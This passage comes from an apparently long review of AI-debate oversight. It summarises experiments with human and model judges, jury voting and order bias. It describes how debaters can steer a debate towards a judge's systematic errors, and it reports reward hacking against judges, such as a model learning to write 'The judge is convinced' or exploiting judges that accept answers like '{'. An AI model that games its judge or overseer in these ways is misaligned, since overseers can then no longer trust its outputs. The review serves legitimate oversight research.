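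A debate about a story the judge hasn't read leaves out much of what makes expertise hard to check. Once the judge has read the line about the invoice, the dispute about Pashkov is nearly settled. No quotation could have settled the 2019 debate about water squirting from two pipes, where both sides knew the physics and neither could find the faulty step. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, but a debater has little room to build such an argument when one sentence from the story can settle the dispute.

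Even with stories, judges had more trouble when quotations were not enough. Khan and colleagues examined wrongly judged debates and found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 per cent of them and required large inferences beyond the text in 14 per cent. They also point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Elasky and colleagues, among others, have since tested debate on questions without a hidden text, using judges that are weaker models than the debaters.

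The stories were also fiction that the judges hadn't read, so the judges had no reason to favor either answer. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. People who ask an AI about a medical treatment or a tax policy will often have made up their minds already.

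## Judges with prior beliefs and systematic errors

Someone who holds a mistaken belief about a medical treatment will probably bring the same bias to every debate about it. Such errors are systematic, meaning that asking the question again produces the same wrong answer. Random errors are easier to handle because a judge can poll more people, as in doubly-efficient debate, so that the errors mostly cancel. UK AISI calls systematic human error a major problem for debate. Even rare errors can do a lot of damage, because debaters can steer the debate towards them.

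### Steering towards a rare mistake

Suppose a judge gets 1 per cent of simple questions wrong. In ordinary grading, where each grade depends on one random question, about 1 per cent of the grades will be wrong.

In a debate, Alice influences which question the judge has to answer. Suppose the judge answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and makes independent errors. Alice has ten ways to argue for a false claim, and she can make each of them end in any of ten questions. The chance that the judge would get all 100 questions right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Otherwise, Alice wins if she knows which question the judge would get wrong and the mistake helps her. She could therefore win about 63 per cent of the debates in which she defends a falsehood, or about 95 per cent if she had 300 questions to choose from.

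The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a debate will turn out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses a better one, the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI-generated safety research. If developers optimize AI systems to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

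Alice can't steer towards a mistake she doesn't know about, so an untrained debater may do much less harm than this example suggests. But training can teach a debater about such mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI trained without an opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

Bob can also make it harder for Alice to steer the debate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he samples the sub-claims, so if Alice is wrong about 17 of the papers she cites, one chance mistake by the judge won't let her win. But all 17 papers might have the same statistical flaw, and a judge who has never learned to recognize it would accept every one.

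### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It starts from the assumption that people don't make too many errors, though nobody knows where the errors are. More precisely, people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob then gets an extra power:

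1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks some of all the possible questions.
2. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
3. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If the assumption holds, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice gains nothing by steering the debate towards those questions. A dishonest Bob can instead mark the questions that matter most to a true argument. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

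This condition can be very demanding. Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can mark 10,000 of them. If Alice's claim depends on a single question, he marks it and she loses. If it depends on a majority of separate answers, and all of them support her, she needs at least 20,001 to keep a majority. A commenter on the post similarly objected that only a tiny fraction of all facts about computer programs bear on whether a particular program will ever stop, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones.

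The choice of μ also matters. If μ describes the questions people normally answer, it may be reasonable to assume that people get 99 per cent of them right. But trained debaters might ask very strange questions, nearly all of which fall in the other 1 per cent. Developers could instead observe the questions that trained debaters ask and base μ on those. They would then have to assume that people are reliable on questions the debaters may have chosen because people get them wrong.

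The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of expert teams who have more time. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", since the safety margin is then set by what keeps debate useful.

Bob can't write out a classifier for every possible question either, so Irving would use a saved copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, much like the copies in cross-examination. The system asks Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up, and resets him every time. It also tests him on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and Irving thinks this could be very hard.

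Other researchers would rather change the judge than the debate rules. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and say that researchers have barely studied these properties. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

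### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the government paid for exploratory research and decided that such flights weren't viable.

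Each participant first answered a broader question, in this case whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers sorted people by their answers into two groups of roughly equal size, one with the right general belief and one with the wrong one. Participants then chose between the two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

In the debate condition, participants then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. The copy defending the false claim about supersonic flight argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", while the other pointed to Concorde. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the claims. Everyone then chose again. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier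 debates.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, similar experiment with 121 claims about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could ask questions in both conditions.

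The table shows the percentage of judges who chose the right answer before and after each session.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, right general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, wrong general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
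| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

In the study by Carro and colleagues, the overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the gains within each belief group and the changes under consultancy were not. The 92 debate judges happened to start with worse accuracy than guessing, well below the 80 consultancy judges. They finished about nine points above the consultancy judges, but groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

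The changes in people's answers are better evidence. Debate moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 in the other direction. Consultancy corrected 16 people and misled 18.

Debate helped people with the wrong general belief, but even after a debate they chose the right claim only 44 per cent of the time, which is too inaccurate for a developer to use them as judges.

Rahman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate over consultancy, at 10 percentage points overall. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, a difference from consultancy that wasn't significant for the skeptics. Much of debate's advantage comes from consultants talking judges out of right answers. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, 22.9 per cent of all consultancies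 turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

The skeptics in this study started at about 60 per cent accuracy on the claims they judged, only a few points below the mainstream judges, presumably because a general attitude to COVID-19 has little bearing on whether, for example, cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The study by Carro and colleagues is a better test of debate's effect on wrong beliefs, because the general belief there had much more bearing on the specific answer. But few people care deeply about exoplanets, so those beliefs may have been easier to change. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves, and no domain experts checked them. At least one is debatable, because whether 3D printing has produced human organs depends on what counts as an organ.

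Carro and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a debate carries over to related claims. For instance, after reading about the 1970s ban, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent, which isn't significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6 per cent on the earlier claims. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result is also compatible with no transfer.

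Neither study trained the debaters against these judges. Carro and colleagues also kept the judges' beliefs from the debaters and assigned each debater a fixed claim. They acknowledge that their results therefore concern average accuracy, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that judges remain reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards.

### Confidence before and after

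In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more often right. Of the judges who had read a debate about the claim they were judging, including some who then discussed it, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those who were at least 75 per cent confident, 74 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent increased accuracy to only 75 per cent and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts. People who had been unsure beforehand seemed to gain about four percentage points more from debate, but the difference wasn't significant.

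Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. The consultancy judges would have done better by always answering 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. Both groups were overconfident, especially above 80 per cent.

### Model judges with and without induced beliefs

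Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges. Most of the models already knew the facts, so they started with high accuracy and had little to gain. Debate produced a statistically significant rise in GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85 to 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85 to 79 per cent under debate was not significant, but its fall from 84 to 77 per cent under consultancy was significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72 to 48 per cent after reading the debates.

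To create judges with wrong beliefs, the researchers instructed the models what to believe about each topic. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54 to 61 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50 to 60, both significant gains. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained only about a point. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become more attached to the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the right belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the wrong one, although neither change was significant.

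These last results are hard to interpret. Each model had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model may have put more weight on one instruction than the other. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges given detailed human profiles were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent for the same kind of judge without a profile and 70.1 per cent for people. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage.

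### When several judges beat one

A developer worried about one judge's blind spots could ask several judges and take the majority verdict. The classical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If judges vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows.

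Suppose that n judges, an odd number, each err with probability q, independently of one another. The majority is wrong with probability

B(n, q) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If each judge errs 20 per cent of the time, a jury of three errs 10.4 per cent of the time and a jury of nine only 2 per cent.

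Real judges share some of their mistakes. A simple way to model this is to suppose that with probability ρ they all vote alike, as if one judge had voted for everybody, and that otherwise they vote independently. The errors of any two judges then have a correlation of ρ, and the majority is wrong with probability

ρq + (1 − ρ) × B(n, q).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.4 and q = 20 per cent, nine judges err about 9 per cent of the time, and adding more cannot bring the error rate below 8 per cent.

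Correlation matters even more if a debater can steer the debate towards particular questions. In the earlier example, a judge gets 1 per cent of questions wrong and a debater can choose among 100 of them. The next table shows the chance that the majority of judges would get at least one of those 100 wrong.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 3% | almost 0 |
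| 0.1 | 63% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 34% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Three judges with independent errors would nearly solve the problem, because a question that fools one of them will rarely fool another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the debater still succeeds a third of the time. Going from three judges to nine then makes almost no difference, because the debater looks for mistakes that most of the judges share.

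A jury can also be worse than a single judge. If 60 per cent of people believe a popular myth, a random person is wrong about it 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of nine random people is wrong 73 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help here, even though the people vote independently, because most people are wrong about this question. A jury with high average accuracy across questions can therefore be almost certain to fail on the one a debater picks.

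### How independent real judges are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine language models from seven families made the same mistakes. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated models could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage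 points.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But small models that check mathematical, scientific and general answers against a reference solution also gain little from voting. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points to accuracies near 89 per cent. When the judges debated their verdicts, accuracy fell in every arrangement.

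Shared training data is a likely reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the models share data, training methods and sometimes weights. By the measure Kohli used, human annotators were worth between 4 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets.

### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues tested juries of both kinds. For the human juries, they counted the votes of groups of three people who had read debates about the same claim. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the juries were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Both increases after debate were significant.

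Most of that improvement came from the debates, though. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after reading a debate. Majority voting added roughly four points, about as much as it would for three independent judges with that accuracy. But when at least two of the three jurors had started with the wrong general belief, the majority verdict was right only 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the other juries.

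In one experiment, discussing a debate with other people didn't make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people who had each read the debate talked it over for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 per cent before the debate to 63.0 per cent after it, which was not significant after correction, and was 62.2 per cent after the discussion. Their average confidence, however, rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two language models instead, one arguing for each side, their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which wasn't significant either.

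Forcing panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus significantly lowered their accuracy, from 49 to 44 per cent. The judge in the minority switched sides 54 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent for judges in the majority. Even without a forced consensus, judges with the right general belief abandoned a correct minority view 26 per cent of the time, while judges with the wrong general belief abandoned an incorrect minority view 18 per cent of the time. Increasing the panel from three to seven copies did not significantly change the final verdicts.

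Panels of different models did better. Discussion significantly raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven, from 58 to 64 per cent, and judges in the minority were now more likely to give way when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues can't say whether mixing models caused this, because they also gave each judge in the mixed panels a different demographic profile. They did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, the arrangement closest to the conditions of Condorcet's theorem.

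## Language-model judges weaker than the debaters

Training an AI through debate could take more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers may have to use language models as judges. Researchers also use them as cheap substitutes for people. In either case the judge should be weaker than the debaters, because a judge that could check the system alone wouldn't need debate. The story experiments made the judge weaker by withholding a text. It is harder to show that debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but less ability.

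### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and had a judge choose between two answers to each question. In three datasets, only the debaters could see the relevant text. In the other six, which included questions about mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

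Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Having the judge answer without a debate is a harder baseline to beat, and the results against it depended on the task. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate. When nothing was hidden and the questions had no images, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

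Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so we can learn little about oversight from its result. That leaves two informative judges, which debate helped slightly or not at all. One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates, but did not try it.

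When an AI consultant argued alone for the answer it would have given anyway, it convinced the judge about as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected right ones somewhat more often. In training, a judge who accepts a model's honest mistakes will reinforce them.

### A critic who is free to agree

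Elasky and colleagues changed the roles in their May 2026 experiments. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. On the puzzles, the debaters solved about 60 per cent alone and the judges 13 or 29 per cent. On the programming problems, the debaters outscored the judges by only 9 to 13 percentage points.

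Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". F1 for "correct" is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, b the number of wrong solutions it approves, and c the number of correct solutions it rejects. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43 per cent.

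The table shows the percentage of solutions misjudged by the judge alone, by the judge after consultancy, by the critic, and by the judge after debate. The last column gives debate's macro-F1 gain over consultancy in percentage points.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge alone | After consultancy | Critic | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 24 | 19 | 9 | 8 | +14.0 |
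| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 37 | 30 | 22 | 19 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 22 | 20 | 11 | 12 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | 17 | 18 | 20 | 17 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | 25 | 24 | 24 | 22 | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant, though the data can't rule out gains of up to about three to five points in the last two cases. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced wrong approvals, which fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all solutions, while wrong rejections barely changed.

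On the programming problems, adding a second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. So the gain doesn't seem to come merely from giving the judge more to read.

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's instructions and on which model is the judge. The judge was originally told to distrust the proposer's defense and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. When Elasky and colleagues removed this advice, the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Using the 122B model as the judge, with the original instructions, reduced the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 83 and 85 per cent throughout, while macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69 to 82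 per cent, so debate was mostly making up for what the judge couldn't do alone.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The first is that the critic is better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The table fits this well. The critic made far fewer mistakes than the lone judge in the three pairings where debate helped, about as many in the smaller Qwen pairing, and more in the gpt-oss pairing.

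The critic was better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, but debate had no effect in two of the pairings, so this advantage isn't enough for debate to help.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them as testimony. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so in at least 88 per cent of the sampled verdicts, whether after consultancy or debate. The gpt-oss judge checked 82 per cent of the time after consultancy but only 31 per cent after debate. The smaller Qwen judge checked 67 per cent of the time after consultancy and 53 per cent after debate.

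One problem asked for a program that builds a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program also accepted 3 and 4. The larger Qwen judge, working alone, retraced the examples in the problem, found nothing wrong and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

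In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table of test results that included a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

Telling a judge to check everything doesn't solve this problem, because a weak judge may check badly. The larger Qwen judge once rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, because of a supposed bug that the preceding line of code ruled out. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges' own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters.

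Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions, and Elasky and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either would be enough alone. The evidence about checking also depends on one model's reading of the verdicts, which no human has verified yet.

In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer who already trusted the critic could have used the critic's opinion directly. The instructions for the programming problems also described a collaborative review that both participants could win. So the experiments show that a weak judge can make good use of a better critic's opinion, but they don't show how the judge would cope with a critic trying to deceive it.

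Honest critics also made mistakes. They objected to correct solutions in less than 2 per cent of the puzzles, but in 3 to 11 per cent of the programming problems. They had often traced the program incorrectly, and an incorrect trace can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program.

The answer key itself can be wrong. In an earlier trial on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, judges seemed to approve 90 per cent of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30 per cent without it. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark, which they found in 57 per cent of its 1,140 tasks. One task required programs to include both the first and the last day of a period, but its test passed only programs that included one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions, so the judge's approval of their programs was counted as an error.

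### The rebuttals made no measurable difference

Elasky and colleagues also tested the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, 94 to 99 per cent of the judge's verdicts matched those it gave after a full debate, and its macro-F1 did not change significantly. For the Gemini pairing, leaving out the rest of the debate cut the estimated cost of judging 120 puzzles from $59 to $15. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one.

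This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which each extra exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. But a program is easy to reject once someone names an input on which it fails, so these tasks may not need a long exchange. The critics also weren't trained to win, and a critic that was might learn to raise false objections if the proposer couldn't reply. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on debates between untrained debaters and leave open whether rebuttals help in training.

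### Letting the models settle it themselves

If weak judges struggle to choose between two experts, the experts could try to agree first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

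Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from the two models without any interaction between them, and 49.2 per cent after debate. With two answers to choose from, the debate result is about the same as guessing.

The judge contributed very little to the higher figure. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was therefore roughly

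P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. In a debate the models always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is just q. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the models agree on the right answer to 60 and the wrong answer to 36, and still disagree about 4. A judge with q = 50 per cent gets 62 right, compared with 50 after debate. A judge with q = 80 per cent gets 63 right, compared with 80.

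This helps explain why disagreement resolution helped only the weakest judges. In a comparison of judges at three levels of ability, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest group but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Always trusting the better of the two models would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than disagreement resolution did overall. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models reason honestly, which a method of oversight can't take for granted, because two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood.

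### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G at a particular game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

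In one study, models played four oversight games, and researchers compared each model's rating in a game with its general Elo, taken from a website where people compare models' answers. In debates over questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch common misconceptions, models with a higher general Elo were better judges. Encouragingly, they were no better at misleading a judge when they were debaters.

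The estimates are less encouraging when the gap is wide. If the overseen model is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general Elo, people would prefer its answers about ten times in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would then succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimated success rate falls further as the gap grows.

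The 51.7 per cent figure is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each dataset supplied 20 questions, and the same debater always spoke first. The figure is therefore too uncertain to show where debate stops working.

### Who speaks first

The order of the arguments can strongly affect the verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. If a debate has one right answer and reversing the order changes the verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that changes its verdict in 58 per cent of such debates would therefore be right only 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the two orders, even if all its other verdicts were right.

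Order affects some judges far more than others. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three models on a dataset of summaries. When the order changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent answers in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it favored whatever came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent in only 142 cases, with a much weaker preference for the second position.

Even if the debaters write simultaneously, one statement has to come first in the transcript, so researchers randomize the order or show the judge both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favored one position in the order, and more so in debates than in other formats. Running every debate in both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, so they consider random order sufficient.

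Random order is enough for measuring an average, but it doesn't correct any individual verdict. If the verdict decides a debater's reward, the developer could have the judge read the transcript in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes with the order. This would double the compute needed for judging.

Model judges may also prefer text from their own family. Kenton and colleagues speculate that this explains why Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than expected from its general ability. Some model judges also favor longer arguments, a bias debaters can learn to exploit in training.

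### What this says about human judges

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models with people who had rated 631 debate speeches. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. The stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. However, the raters judged how good each speech was, and a good speech can defend a false claim.

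In the study by Carro and colleagues, the same debates made people more accurate and all three small open models less accurate, although only Gemma-3-4B's drop was statistically significant. The people and the models were all much less capable than the debater, so the size of that gap can't explain the opposite results. They may differ partly because people started with more mistakes to correct than Gemma did.

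People may also have different biases from models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater defending the truth spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. The models in *BayesJudge* tended to favour what came second, although they were comparing summaries. An experiment with model judges could therefore miss a weakness that debaters would find in people, or reveal one that people don't have.

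The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose are probably more useful for human judges than the gains they measured. A developer could test whether a critic is better than people at spotting wrong answers, and whether people check its objections or simply accept them. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar test on a small set of questions with known answers before anyone relies on debate. But people need scalable oversight most for questions whose answers nobody knows, and a critic that spots errors better than people on the test set may not do so on those questions.

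## Training debaters against a fixed judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debaters that had not been trained to win, and training changes what the judge reads. If one answer in a thousand happens to exploit a weakness in the judge, it gets a high reward, and the model learns to write more answers like it. The judge soon sees far more of these answers than any earlier test contained.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics problems. The model had no opponent and could not reason at length before answering. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Requiring three models from different developers to agree didn't help much, as the panel still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

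A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will hold up. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a model against judges that sometimes accepted absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They first taught the model to give such answers occasionally, because it almost never did so on its own. For each kind of absurd answer, they then calculated

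exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the model's answers that are of this kind, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the model uses 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the trick that had the highest exposure. In only six of them was this also the trick the judge accepted most often.

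Two of the judges were 97.9 and 93.3 per cent accurate on the model's ordinary answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems and the less accurate judge on 13 per cent, a difference that wasn't visible in their accuracy on ordinary answers.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Their algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/8q), which is 0.54 if the judge accepts six answers but 2.47 if it accepts only one. An answer that tricks the judge therefore gets the most weight on problems that the model can't yet solve.

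### Debaters trained on stories

Anthropic (2023) described an early project to train debaters by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself, but the training didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Llama3-8B, to debate stories that the judge couldn't see. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier human verdicts, partly to make its probabilities more accurate.

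At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each, scored each speech by the judge's average confidence at the end, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They didn't need to know which answer was right.

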